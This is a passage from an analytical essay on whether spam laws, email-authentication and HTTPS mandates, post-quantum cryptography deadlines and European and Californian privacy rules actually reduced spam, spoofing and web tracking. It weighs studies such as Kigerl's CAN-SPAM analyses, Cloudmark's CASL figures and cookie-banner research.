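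Email users noticed little improvement. When the Pew Research Center surveyed them in March 2004, just over half said they were receiving as much spam as before, and slightly more of the rest reported an increase than a decrease.

### Two attempts to measure the effect

Kigerl, a criminologist, made the first serious attempt to separate the law's effect from the existing trend. He used an interrupted time series with the break at 1 January 2004. His data were 2,071,965 messages from the 131 months between February 1998 and December 2008, taken from an archive of mail sent to addresses that exist only to attract spam.

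He found no observable effect on volume. His estimate was a fall of about 12 percent, but monthly volumes varied so much that the margin of error runs from a fall of about 55 percent to a rise of about 70 percent. A collapse in spam in January 2004 is therefore unlikely, but a reduction that most email users would have welcomed is possible, so his results don't support his conclusion that the Act had no influence on volume. His model also tested for a sudden jump, so it could have missed a gradual change.

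In 2006 the archive's owner began accepting mail sent to misspelt versions of his addresses, which produced an enormous spike in the data. Kigerl reduced the spike's influence by analysing logarithms, and his monthly counts still tracked the FTC's quite closely, with a correlation of 0.81. He had no comparison group, and he worried that spam was bound to grow in those years whatever Congress did, because the internet was growing.

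He found no detectable change in the proportion of messages with an unsubscribe option or a postal address. The proportion with an accurate subject line fell from 81 percent to about 72 percent, but that decline had begun around 2002, and his software often disagreed with a human reader about which subject lines were accurate. About 46 percent of the messages he could locate came from American internet addresses, and the law did not visibly change that share. He regarded this result as inconclusive because spammers can forge the information used to locate their messages.

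In his later study, *Deterring Spammers*, Kigerl replaced the single break with 13 monthly measures of enforcement, coded from news articles, because a law that nobody enforces is unlikely to change anything on its first day. He also used a larger sample of 5,490,905 messages received between March 1998 and November 2013. In *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015), he explains that months with more trials and convictions tended to precede months with less spam. Fines made no difference, perhaps because successful spammers could afford them. More days in detention were associated with less spam, but more news reports of detentions were associated with more. Kigerl suggests that very short detentions embolden other spammers.

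He describes the deterrent effect only as possible, which is about right. If none of the 13 measures had any real effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a roughly even chance that at least one would look significant at the usual 5 percent threshold. That is a reason to be suspicious of a surprising result like the emboldening effect. His dissertation, *Evaluation of the CAN SPAM Act* (2014), does control for economic and technological trends, which helps. But press coverage is an imperfect record of enforcement, and even a real link between convictions and spam need not be deterrence. A few operators sent a great deal of mail, so jailing one could cut the total without deterring anyone else.

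Neither study rules out that stronger enforcement would have worked, but there has been little of it. According to Adaptive Security's *CAN-SPAM Act Requirements*, the largest penalty under the Act is the $2.95 million that the security camera company Verkada agreed to pay in August 2024. Verkada is a legitimate business with a known address, unlike the people who send most spam.

### Canada tries opt-in

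Canada's anti-spam law, CASL, took effect on 1 July 2014 and went much further than CAN-SPAM. It requires businesses to get consent before they send marketing messages, and it applies to anyone writing to a Canadian address. The regulator soon fined Compu-Finder $1.1 million. The training company was the subject of 26 percent of the complaints about its industry.

The most widely quoted figures come from Cloudmark (2015), an email security company that counted the mail passing through its own filters. Over roughly the first eight months, spam sent from Canada fell by 37 percent and all email received by Canadians fell by 29 percent. The share of received mail that was spam barely changed, from 16.5 to 16.6 percent.

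The first figure is reasonably good evidence that the law had some effect. Information Age's *Canada's anti-spam law* notes that spam from other places grew over the same period, which gives a rough comparison. However, most of the benefit went abroad, because 78 percent of Canadian spam went to the United States.

The other two figures imply that the spam Canadians received also fell by 29 percent, although ITBusiness.ca's *CASL reduces spam received by Americans, but not Canadians* reported no significant change in its amount. A Canadian who received 1,000 emails a month before the law, 165 of them spam, would have received 710 afterwards, 118 of them spam. Cloudmark's explanation was that marketers without proper consent had stopped writing while professional spammers carried on. But if only legitimate mail had fallen, she would still have received 165 spam messages out of 710, and the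 spam share would have risen to 23 percent.

Something else must have contributed. Some American spam may have stopped because the law covered it too. Cloudmark's sample may also have shrunk, for example if an internet provider stopped using its filter, which would have cut both kinds of mail equally. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee suggested that everyone was just emailing less (openparliament.ca, 2017). Eight months of data from one company are not enough to determine the cause.

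*Canada's anti-spam legislation*, a page from the federal industry department (ISED), says that Canada was home to seven of the world's top 100 spamming organisations in 2014 and to none by 2019. Spammers who moved abroad would also disappear from that count. ISED adds that the global spam rate fell from 90 percent in 2015 to 45.1 percent in 2021 and attributes this partly to legislation such as CASL, but a worldwide fall is weak evidence that one country's law was effective.

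The law affected lawful marketers. Kevin Gallant of the email marketing firm Yesmail reports in *Sad To See You Go* that one company's new Canadian subscribers fell from 48,311 in October 2013 to 8,166 a year later, a drop of 83 percent. Some of those missing subscribers were a loss to the business, but others may never have wanted to subscribe. Geist (2017) cites a benchmark in which 90 percent of commercial emails to Canadians reached the inbox, compared with 77 percent in the United States. He attributes the difference to less spam and better mailing lists. In its review of the law, the House of Commons INDU Committee asked the government to clarify several provisions, including the definition of consent, before considering whether to let recipients sue.

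CASL therefore probably worked against marketers in the grey area between advertising and spam. Ken Simpson, who ran the Canadian anti-spam company MailChannels, expected it to do little about spam for pills and pornography, because the sellers were abroad and did not fear Canadian regulators.

### Following the money

Spammers selling pills still need to get paid, and in *Click Trajectories* (2011) the computer scientists Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues worked out how. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010, some from anti-spam companies and some from botnet software that they ran in a contained environment. Their programs visited the links, grouped the sites by similarity and identified the sales organisation behind each one. The researchers then made more than 100 purchases by credit card.

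One of their examples began with a Viagra advertisement from a botnet called Grum. The link led to a web address registered in Russia nine days earlier, with supporting computers in China and Brazil. A payment page hosted in Turkey took the order, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later the pills arrived from Chennai, India. The spammer's only role was to advertise, for a commission that is usually 30 to 50 percent.

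Most links in this chain are easy to replace. A seller who loses a web address can register another the same day, and can readily find hosting companies that ignore complaints. Banks were the exception, with just three handling payments for 95 percent of the spam-advertised drugs, fake luxury goods and counterfeit software in the study. One of them, in Azerbaijan, processed over 60 percent of the researchers' purchases, according to the project's website, ICSI's *Click Trajectories*.

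This comes close to meeting Kraakman's third condition for a good gatekeeper, that wrongdoers should have few alternatives. It also deals with much of the offshore problem, because even foreign banks had to belong to Visa or MasterCard to accept ordinary credit cards, and the networks' contracts let them fine or expel members. A test purchase can identify the bank, and after a complaint the card network can press it to drop the seller. Levchenko and colleagues concluded that whatever pressure the networks were applying in 2010 was not enough.

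The card networks then became more active. *Priceless*, by McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, followed sellers' banking relationships for two years, combining the researchers' own purchases with campaigns by brand owners and card networks to cut sellers off. Google (2015) later listed disrupting payments to illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software shops among its academic partners' successes. The complaints and contracts did not depend on a spam law.

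Evidence from a related market suggests that if sellers moved to another way of getting paid, many customers would not follow. In *Undermining Cybercrime*, Pandey, Brunt and McCoy studied the leaked customer database of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. After researchers and police disrupted its access to PayPal, the service turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had paid by conventional means were unlikely to switch.

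Card networks can close a shop's merchant account, but this affects only spam that sells something. A thief who sends a fake bank message to steal passwords does not need a merchant account. The FTC warned as early as 2005 that spammers were turning to this kind of fraud and to spyware, InternetNews reported.

### Was the law badly designed, or was spam out of reach?

Rebecca Coyne, in Issues in Science and Technology (2026), puts most of the blame on Congress. In her account, legislators accepted the idea that the internet was an ungovernable Wild West, an idea that served advertisers well. They chose an opt-out rule, denied recipients the right to sue, gave the FTC no new resources and covered only commercial email. Pre-emption then stopped the states from trying anything bolder. She compares this to the current push to pre-empt state AI laws.

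Coyne's best example is the fax machine. In 1991 Congress banned unsolicited fax advertising outright, and the courts upheld the ban because senders were shifting their costs onto recipients. Email spam also shifts costs onto recipients. Finn Brunton, a historian of spam, agrees with her in *Alternative Visions of the Internet* (Issues in Science and Technology) that today's internet is the result of decisions people could have made differently.

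However, a fax advertiser had to pay for each call and could not easily route it through a stranger's machine in another country. Coyne acknowledges that spam is difficult to trace and that no state was going to write a perfect law. She reports that AOL, then one of the largest email providers, saw a 10 percent increase in spam from overseas after CAN-SPAM. That could mean American spammers were moving abroad or just using foreign computers.

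Canada is the closest thing to a test of her preferred approach. It adopted opt-in with large fines, which seems to have most affected businesses that had something to lose. Offshore spammers were already breaking CAN-SPAM's much weaker rules, so it is hard to see why a requirement to obtain consent, or to write "ADV" in the subject line, would have stopped them. Private lawsuits would have run into the same trouble. In December 2004 a federal judge in Iowa ordered three companies to pay an internet provider $1 billion over spam, but a plaintiff who wins such a judgment gains only the money it can collect.

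Still, "offshore" can be misleading, because spam can come from a foreign machine while the person profiting from it is within reach of an American court. Cloudmark describes Acquinity, a Florida company that earned over $100 million a year at its peak, much of it through illegal or exploitative schemes. Soon after the FTC sued Acquinity, Cloudmark saw a sharp fall in the number of Romanian internet addresses sending spam. Cloudmark asks whether this was a coincidence, and the timing doesn't prove that the lawsuit caused the fall. More than half the spam that Canadians received in Cloudmark's study came from the United States.

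Coyne is right that spam could be governed, and better-funded prosecutors would probably have caught more domestic operators. Her argument about pre-emption is weaker, because the state laws against deception survived and the provisions that Congress cancelled would mainly have bound senders who were willing to obey. The most promising way to reach the other senders was through banks, but CAN-SPAM did not make banks responsible and, as far as the evidence goes, neither did the state laws.

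About 160 billion spam emails are now sent every day, nearly half of all email by Coyne's figures. That share is close to the one Congress complained about in 2003 but well below the 97 percent Microsoft reported in 2009. Mailbox providers filter out most spam before it reaches an inbox, and the largest now require bulk senders to prove which domain their mail comes from.

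## How email authentication and web encryption spread

Because the 1982 protocol that carries email does not verify senders, anyone can put a tax office's address in the "From" line. Engineers later added three checks, together called *email authentication*, to show whether a message comes from the domain it names (the part of an address after the @ sign). The protocol does not require these checks, but the US government ordered its own agencies to use them, and Google made them a condition of reaching Gmail users. Websites moved to encrypted connections under similar pressure from a government order and large companies.

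### How a receiving server checks a message

SPF (Sender Policy Framework), which dates from 2003, lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the IP addresses of machines that may send its mail. The receiving server checks whether the machine delivering a message is on the list. With DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail), the sending server signs each message with a secret cryptographic key, and the receiving server verifies the signature with a matching public key that the domain's owner has published.

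A thief can pass both SPF and DKIM and still deceive the reader, because an email carries more than one sender address. SPF checks the address that servers use among themselves, which the reader normally never sees. The thief can register a domain, list his own machine as an approved sender and sign his messages with the domain's key, while the "From" line shows the tax office. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) closes this gap. According to the guidance in CISA's *BOD 18-01*, a message passes DMARC only if the domain in the visible "From" line matches a domain that passed SPF or DKIM, though it need not match both.

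DMARC also lets the domain's owner publish a policy for messages that fail. Under "none", the owner gives no instruction, and receiving servers treat the messages as they otherwise would. Under "quarantine", failed messages go to the junk folder. Under "reject", the receiving server refuses them. The owner can also ask for regular reports on which machines are sending mail in its name. NIST, the US standards agency, advises owners to begin at "none" so that the reports can help them avoid mistakes. An organisation that goes straight to "reject" risks blocking its own legitimate mail, such as payslips.

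Passing all three checks proves only that an email really comes from the domain it shows. A criminal who registers a lookalike domain, perhaps with one letter changed, can authenticate it as thoroughly as a bank can authenticate its own.

### An order to federal agencies

On 16 October 2017 the US Department of Homeland Security issued Binding Operational Directive 18-01, which federal agencies must obey. Agencies had 30 days to submit a plan and 90 days to publish a DMARC policy of at least "none" for every domain. Within 120 days they had to serve all public websites over encrypted connections and switch off several obsolete forms of encryption. By 16 October 2018 every domain had to have a DMARC policy of "reject". Agencies reported their progress every 30 days, and the department scanned their systems from outside to verify it. The directive did not cover national security systems or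 certain Defense Department and intelligence systems.

Agencies adopted DMARC quickly after the directive. When it came out, about 18 percent of federal domains had a DMARC policy and fewer than 10 percent were at "reject". A year later, 85 percent had a policy and 74 percent were at "reject". These figures come from Agari, a company that sells DMARC services, in what is now Fortra's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018).

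Large companies did not have to adopt DMARC. In 2018, before the federal deadline, Agari found that 81 percent of federal domains had a DMARC policy, while 67 percent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had none, according to MediaPost's *Most Executive Branch Domains Now Employ DMARC*. The federal share had risen 63 points since the directive came out in October 2017. Only 33 percent of the Fortune 500 had a policy in 2018, so their share could have risen by at most 33 points over the same period, at least 30 points less than the federal gain.

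The two groups are not perfectly comparable. Many federal domains send no mail, which makes "reject" easy to adopt, and large companies probably rely more on outside marketing firms, which makes it harder. But the gap opened within a year, and it is hard to name another cause that would have affected federal domains but largely missed big companies.

Voluntary adoption elsewhere has been much slower. *Lazy Gatekeepers* (Czybik, Horlboge and Rieck, 2023) cites a 2014 survey that found SPF records on about 37 percent of the million most popular domains, and its own 2023 scan found them on 60 percent of a similar list. The researchers also emailed 111,951 operators of domains with faulty records. Two weeks later, the operators had corrected 3.3 percent of the entries. That was a short period, and the researchers expected more corrections to follow. Agencies under the directive, by contrast,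 had a deadline and someone checking.

Chile's experience suggests that a more general law can leave email authentication faulty. Its cybersecurity law came into force in January 2025, and that December the government designated 915 organisations as vital. Mellafe (2026), in *The Coverage Gap*, reports that 84 percent of them have faulty email authentication and recommends a Chilean version of the American directive. He argues that a law needs technical requirements that outsiders can check. It is too early to judge the Chilean law, but the American results fit his argument, since anyone could look up an agency's DMARC policy and see whether it had missed the deadline.

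### What the federal figures left out

Other companies measured compliance with the same deadline and found lower rates. SecurityWeek's *Many Federal Agencies Fail to Meet DMARC Implementation Deadline* (2018) compares three of them. Agari found 74 percent of 1,144 domains at "reject", Proofpoint found just over 60 percent of 1,311 compliant, and Valimail found half of 1,315 compliant.

The figures differ partly because Proofpoint also checked for SPF and Valimail published its count a week before the deadline. The companies also used domain lists of different sizes. Agari's 851 domains at "reject" are 74 percent of its own list but would be 65 percent of Valimail's.

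Lists that include exempt agencies also understate compliance. In Agari's breakdown, 61 of the 167 domains without a policy belonged to the Defense Department, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other intelligence bodies. Removing all 65 of those bodies' domains raises the share of domains at "reject" from 74 to 79 percent.

Other omissions make the agencies' record look better than it was. Valimail found that 63 percent of the compliant domains did not send email. Setting "reject" on such a domain is easy because there is no legitimate mail to block. By Valimail's figures, only about 240 of the 1,315 domains both sent email and complied. Protecting the unused domains still has some value, since a thief can forge an address at any government domain and the public does not know which ones are in use. But the harder work remained, since 250 of the 278 domains that Agari found with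 no policy or only "none" were in active use.

Active domains are harder partly because organisations do not always know who sends mail for them. In August 2018 the inspector general of the National Archives examined the agency's record in *NARA's Compliance with Binding Operational Directive 18-01* (Springs, 2018). The department's scans that June had scored the Archives at 94 percent for websites and 73 percent for email, but the email score left out messages that vendors sent on the Archives' behalf. Security staff knew of two such vendors. The inspector general found others, including one that notified employees when the Archives activated its emergency plan.

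By October, Agari counted 21 of the Archives' 22 domains at "reject". That count does not establish whether the Archives had found every vendor by then. If it had missed any, its new policy could have blocked its own emergency notices.

An SPF record can also be too loose to give much protection. Czybik and colleagues found SPF records on 56.5 percent of the 12 million domains they scanned, but 34.7 percent of the domains let more than 100,000 addresses send mail in their name. An attacker who can send from one of those addresses, for instance by renting space from the same hosting company, may pass the check.

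### Gmail's conditions for senders

The federal directive applied to just over a thousand domains, while Google's rules apply to anyone who writes to Gmail's roughly 2.5 billion users. In 2022 Google began requiring some form of authentication on all mail to Gmail addresses. According to *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023), an announcement by a Gmail product manager, the number of unauthenticated messages that users received then fell by 75 percent.

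In February 2024, Google set stricter rules for anyone sending more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses. These bulk senders had to authenticate their mail more strongly, keep spam below a set rate, offer one-click unsubscribing and process unsubscribe requests within two days, whereas the CAN-SPAM Act allows ten business days. Yahoo introduced similar requirements.

Google later reported that unauthenticated messages fell 65 percent and that there were 265 billion fewer of them in 2024, according to Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. If both numbers describe the same change, Gmail users went from receiving about 408 billion such messages a year to about 143 billion. Valimail saw 2.5 million domains add authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024, about 2,000 times the number of federal domains on Agari's list.

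Gmail nearly meets Kraakman's condition that wrongdoers should lack alternatives, because a sender has no other way to reach a Gmail inbox. Google also doesn't have to find or sue anyone, because the receiving server tests messages automatically. An offshore spammer could ignore CAN-SPAM at little risk, but his messages would still have to pass that test.

But the new policies were often weak. Valimail, which sells DMARC tools and so has an interest in stricter settings, complains that most email marketers stopped at "none" and did not ask for reports, doing little more than Gmail and Yahoo required. The federal directive covered far fewer domains but required "reject".

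Gmail's record partly supports the restraint view, because no law required Google to act. But the change was slow, since Google began to insist on authentication 19 years after SPF appeared and about 18 years after Gmail launched. A small mailbox provider could hardly have gone first, because most senders would have ignored its rule and its customers would have lost legitimate messages, so only a provider too large for senders to ignore could impose the change alone.

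### Whether phishing fell

Google's figures measure unauthenticated mail rather than phishing, a fraud in which a criminal poses as a trusted organisation, usually to steal passwords or money. The count falls when honest senders publish the right records and when Gmail rejects forged messages, but also when criminals authenticate their own domains. If a thief who used to send 1,000 messages in a bank's name now sends 1,000 from an authenticated lookalike domain, unauthenticated mail falls by 1,000 while the amount of phishing stays the same.

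That thief may still deceive fewer people, because an attentive reader can spot a false domain and a filter can learn to block it. Kumaran says the 2022 rule helped Gmail block billions of malicious messages more precisely. This is plausible, but it concerns filtering and does not show how often fraud succeeds.

Before the 2024 rules, Gmail was already blocking more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day. On those figures, up to 15 million a day could still get through. A fall in that number, or in the money people lose to messages that forge a protected domain, would be much better evidence of reduced harm than a rise in the number of DMARC policies.

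The federal directive changed the deployed systems, and the comparison with the Fortune 500 suggests that agencies would have moved more slowly without it. But here too, adoption figures don't show whether fewer people lost money to fake government emails.

### Encrypting the web

The 1996 standard for web pages did not include encryption, so anyone positioned between a visitor and a website could read or alter the data they exchanged. HTTPS, the encrypted version, became a standard in 2000. A site using HTTPS proves its identity with a *certificate*, a digital credential from an organisation that browsers trust, and encrypts the connection. For years HTTPS was rare outside payments. Bucknall and colleagues cite a finding that half of the most popular websites still used unencrypted connections by default in 2017, and that most smaller sites did not support HTTPS.

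Let's Encrypt, a service that issues free certificates, removed much of the cost and difficulty of encrypting a site. Browser makers then gave site owners a financial reason to encrypt by warning visitors about unencrypted sites. For example, a small shop that earns $20,000 a year online would gain almost nothing by spending $300 on encryption if browsers gave no warning. If a warning drove away 2 percent of its business, the shop would lose $400 a year by not encrypting. A free certificate would strengthen the case for encrypting by reducing the $300 expense.

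The federal government began contributing in 2015, when the White House budget office told agencies to move all their public websites to HTTPS by the end of 2016. Agencies also had to use HSTS, an instruction that tells browsers to connect to a site only over HTTPS. In 2017 the registry for .gov addresses began arranging for browsers to apply that rule automatically to new federal domains. According to CISA, the policy put the government ahead of the private sector.

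The mandate explains the spread of HTTPS on federal websites well, but its spread elsewhere poorly. It did not apply to private sites, and most smaller ones still lacked HTTPS after its deadline. Free certificates and browser warnings affected the whole web. The mandate may have helped other sites indirectly, because some agencies persuaded their suppliers to add HSTS to products that other customers also bought. But companies and non-profit groups were probably responsible for most of the spread.

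Servers also had to stop accepting old encryption. Most modern software had stopped using SSLv2, an early version from 1995, because it was so weak, but many servers still accepted it. Researchers then showed, with an attack called DROWN, that leaving SSLv2 available could expose traffic encrypted with newer versions. The 2017 directive ordered agencies to switch off SSLv2 and several other obsolete methods, including 3DES. In September 2018, the department had to grant a temporary exception for 3DES on mail servers because removing it was proving too difficult, even though the government had authority over its own systems.

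### Why three other upgrades lagged

DNSSEC, which lets a computer verify entries in the internet's directory of names, has the lowest adoption of the upgrades that Bucknall and colleagues examine, still in single digits after 21 years. A domain's owner can sign its directory entries, but the signatures protect only users whose internet provider or other directory service checks them. Owners and directory services therefore each have little reason to adopt DNSSEC until more of the other group does. A site that adopts HTTPS, by contrast, protects its own visitors at once, even if no other site does.

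RPKI deals with a weakness in how networks direct traffic. Networks announce to one another which addresses they can reach, but the original system does not verify these announcements. A network that announces someone else's addresses, by accident or on purpose, can draw in traffic meant for them. RPKI lets the holder of a block of addresses publish a signed record of which network may announce it. The record protects the holder only if other networks discard announcements that contradict it. Coverage reached 50 percent only recently, and Bucknall and colleagues attribute the delay to organisational problems similar to those that held back DNSSEC.

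IPv6, the newer addressing system, still reaches only about half of internet users, mainly because it is incompatible with the old one.

None of these upgrades had anything like the browser warning, which ordinary users could see and which gave website owners a reason to act. A sender's DMARC policy is also useless if receiving servers ignore it. But a few mailbox providers receive a large share of the world's email, so a handful of decisions could get that share checked, whereas DNSSEC and RPKI need thousands of separate operators to do the checking.

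### The switch to post-quantum cryptography

Much of the encryption on the internet relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in a useful time. A large enough quantum computer could solve some of them. NIST has therefore approved replacement methods, called *post-quantum cryptography*, and organisations now have to install them in systems already in use.

Delay is risky even before such a computer exists, because an adversary can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later, and nothing done afterward can protect the messages already collected. Suppose messages must stay secret for ten years, the switch takes four years, and an adversary can decrypt the old encryption eight years from now. A message sent just before the switch must stay secret until year fourteen, so it will be exposed for six years. If the switch takes six months, the longest exposure falls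 to two and a half years.

A 2022 national security memorandum set the US government's earlier target of 2035 (The Hacker News, 2026). An executive order of 22 June 2026 brought this forward for the most important civilian federal systems (Federal Register, 2026). They must use the new methods for *key establishment*, the step in which two computers agree on a secret key, by the end of 2030, and for digital signatures by the end of 2031. Putting key establishment first makes sense because attackers could record traffic now and decrypt it later, whereas they can't forge signatures until they have the means.

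On 2 December 2026, NSA (2026) told owners and suppliers of national security systems to "immediately accelerate" the switch to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the advisory asked them to list the encryption they use, move to the latest version of the protocol behind HTTPS and set priorities for equipment they cannot update. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency also warned that some equipment on sale today may be impossible to secure later.

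Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and three other companies backed the government's call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, urged organisations to follow its existing timetable. Its target date for the highest-priority work has not changed, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026).

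On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed part of the reason for the urgency. Each said that, while testing unreleased AI models, it had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the government, and said that these were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both moved the switch of their own systems up from several years away to the first half of 2027.

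| Who | What has to change | Date | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US national security systems | New purchases | 1 January 2027 | Mandatory |
| Anthropic and OpenAI | Their own systems | First half of 2027 | Company target |
| Google | Its own encryption | 2029 | Company target |
| US civilian agencies | Key establishment in the most important systems | 31 December 2030 | Mandatory |
| US federal contractors | Compliance with NIST's standards | 31 December 2030 | Rule that officials must propose |
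| UK organisations with high-value data or critical systems | Highest-priority work | 1 January 2031 | Official guidance |
| US civilian agencies | Digital signatures in the most important systems | 31 December 2031 | Mandatory |

All three company targets are earlier than the deadlines for civilian agencies. If the companies meet their targets, an evaluator should be careful about crediting the executive order with the change. The order is more likely to matter for agencies and contractors that would otherwise put the work off. Its coverage of systems already in use should also help, while the January 2027 rule for national security systems applies to new purchases and leaves installed equipment for later.

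The post-quantum standards may also need replacing. Otto reports that separate research by Anthropic weakened the mathematics behind two of NIST's standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The company said its method did not break either in practice, but it was somewhat less confident in them over the long run. Security specialists therefore recommend *crypto-agility*, the ability to change an encryption method without rebuilding the system around it. This is close to Collingridge's advice to make decisions that are easy to correct. If a rule only names an approved algorithm, organisations could face the same expensive job again. Also requiring replaceable encryption would make the next switch cheaper. Neither requirement would help equipment that nobody can update.

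## Whether privacy law has reduced web tracking

Encryption stops outsiders from reading what passes between a visitor and a website, but it does not stop other companies from tracking the visitor through the site. Most web pages load material from other firms, such as advertising networks, which can recognise the same browser on many different sites. European law has required websites to ask permission for this tracking since 2011, and Californians have had a right to stop businesses selling their data since 2020. Privacy notices are now everywhere, but a page can display one and still track its visitors as much as before.

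### How a cookie follows someone between sites

Suppose a news site's page contains an invisible image hosted on an advertising company's server. When a reader opens the page, her browser fetches the image, and the server responds with a cookie containing the number 123. A week later she visits a shoe shop's website, which contains an image from the same company. Her browser returns the cookie when it fetches that image, so the company learns that the person who read the news story is now looking at shoes. Such a cookie is called a *third-party cookie* because it comes from a site other than the one she chose to visit.

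*SoK*, a review of 255 research papers by Vekaria, Beugin and colleagues (2026), reports that advertisers began using cookies for tracking almost as soon as the technology appeared in the 1990s. Today 92 percent of web pages contain at least one third-party tracker. Trackers also match their identifiers with each other's. A firm that identifies a browser as 123 can tell another firm, which identifies it as 987, that both numbers refer to the same browser.

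### What the laws require

The EU's ePrivacy Directive requires a website to get consent before it stores or reads anything on a visitor's device, unless the service strictly needs it. A cookie that remembers the contents of a shopping basket qualifies for this exception, but an advertising cookie does not.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, sets the standard for valid consent. People must actively agree, and the EU's highest court has held that a pre-ticked box does not count. Regulators also expect refusing consent to be as easy as giving it. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that target people in the EU, and fines can reach 4 percent of a company's worldwide annual revenue.

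The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) has the opposite default. A business may track people until they object, but it must provide a link labeled "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information" and obey opt-out signals from browsers. The Act covers only for-profit businesses that earn at least $25 million a year, trade in the data of at least 100,000 Californians or households, or make at least half their revenue from selling or sharing data. Even after someone opts out, a site may pass data to contractors that may not use it for their own purposes.

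A person who does nothing should therefore go untracked in Europe but may be tracked in California. However, European websites usually show visitors a consent banner, and visitors often click whatever closes it.

### Reject buttons in 30 countries

Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues (2026), in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance*, tested whether cookie banners let people refuse cookies. They used two public web archives to rebuild old versions of 11,364 websites from the 27 EU countries, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. For 25 dates between September 2018 and September 2024, their software loaded each archived page, looked for a banner and identified its buttons.

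The software found a banner on 2,479 sites throughout the period. The number of these sites offering both "accept" and "reject" rose from 73 (2.94 percent) in 2018, when the GDPR took effect, to 760 (30.66 percent) in 2024. More than two-thirds still did not offer both options.

To see whether regulators made a difference, Dimova and colleagues counted each country's cookie cases and checked whether its data protection authority had published guidance on banners. Reject buttons tended to be more common in countries with more cases (a correlation of 0.42), and the correlation with guidance was stronger (0.62). They found that in 2024, reject buttons appeared on an average of 38 percent of banners in the 12 countries with guidance and 24 percent in the ten without.

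These comparisons cover only 23 countries, and the guidance in Austria and Belgium dates from 2023, too late to explain the results for most of the period. Slovakia reached 43 percent with no recorded cases and no guidance. A country whose people care about privacy may also have both an active regulator and careful websites, without one causing the other.

France is a better test because the timing is clearer. At the turn of 2022 its regulator, the CNIL, fined Google €150 million and Facebook €60 million because their banners did not put a reject button alongside the accept button. In March 2022, 16 percent more French sites had a reject button, and a further 22 percent did by September. Google changed its banner across the EU, and Meta, Facebook's owner, made similar changes outside France. Neither the CNIL's 2020 recommendation on cookies nor the end of its grace period in March 2021 had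 produced such an increase. In France, fines seem to have led websites to add reject buttons after guidance had failed to.

The French sample is small, however. The software found banners on at most 137 French sites, so neither increase can represent more than about 30 sites. One of the researchers works for the CNIL, which has an interest in showing that its fines worked. The largest EU-wide increase came in 2024, with no obvious fine to explain it. Dimova and colleagues suggest that guidelines EU regulators issued in October 2023 may have contributed.

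The method also misses many banners. The archives collected pages from American addresses, so they lack the banners that some sites show only to Europeans. A hand check of 500 sites showed that the software had detected 53 percent of the banners. The share of consent-software banners that the method missed rose from 41 to 50 percent, which may distort the trend. The software also missed about a third of the banners that lacked a reject button, so the true compliance rate in 2024 may be lower than 30.66 percent.

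Having a reject button is also a narrow test of compliance. In the country comparisons, a button counted even if it was on a second screen, an arrangement the CNIL punished. National regulators have not always agreed on this, and Italy's guidance opposed giving refusal an equal place on the first screen.

### Why consent software added little

Many sites buy their banners from *consent management platforms*, companies that supply ready-made consent software. The share of sites using one rose from 12 percent in 2018 to 40 percent in 2024. OneTrust, Cookiebot and Google Funding Choices together had 62 percent of this market in 2024. These firms seem well placed to act as gatekeepers, because one could add a reject button to thousands of sites in a single update.

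Dimova and colleagues found little sign that consent-banner platforms had driven the spread of reject buttons. The buttons spread at a similar pace on sites that built their own banners, and no major platform had them on nearly all its customers' sites. The platforms provide a default design, but site owners can change it, and those who earn money from advertising want visitors to accept. Rasaii, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Intractable Cookie Crumbs*, cite an experiment in which removing the refusal option from the first screen raised consent by about 23 percent.

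Pressure on the site owners worked better. In May 2021 noyb, an Austrian privacy campaign group, sent complaints to 500 websites that used OneTrust. By August, 42 percent had fixed their problems. Across the archived sites, the share of OneTrust banners with a reject button rose from 33 percent in March 2021 to 47 percent at the end of 2022.

The choice of consent platform may still matter. In 2024, reject buttons appeared on 55 percent of Cookiebot banners, 27 percent of home-made ones and 13 percent of those from a free product called Cookies Consent. Cookiebot's defaults may be better, or careful website owners may be more likely to choose it. Platforms did little while regulators mostly pursued their customers, but that doesn't show what platforms would do if a rule made them liable for the banners they supply.

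### Whether tracking fell

A reject button reduces tracking only if people use it and the site honours their choice. The most favourable evidence that privacy law has reduced tracking comes from *Global Web, Local Privacy?*, in which Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) loaded the same 525 popular websites from servers in ten countries and counted connections to trackers. Pages contacted 50.5 percent fewer trackers when visited from Germany or Spain than from the eight countries outside the EU. Tracking was highest in Australia and California, which both let companies track people until they opt out.

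Because the websites were the same, a different mix of sites cannot explain the gap. Differences in the advertising market might explain it, since a site may have less reason to load trackers for visitors whom advertisers pay less to reach. But for 36 of the sites, the researchers found that leaving the banner alone cut trackers by 48.5 percent in Germany, which suggests that many sites wait for consent.

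The protection therefore depends heavily on what visitors click. Suppose a page contacts 20 trackers when a visitor accepts and 10 when she does nothing. If 80 percent of visitors accept, the average is 18, so the rule has reduced tracking by a tenth. But a test that never clicks "accept" would show tracking cut in half.

Phone apps show less improvement. *Before and after GDPR*, a 2021 study of mobile apps, found no change in the distribution of trackers that the law could explain. It also found signs that a few companies dominated the market.

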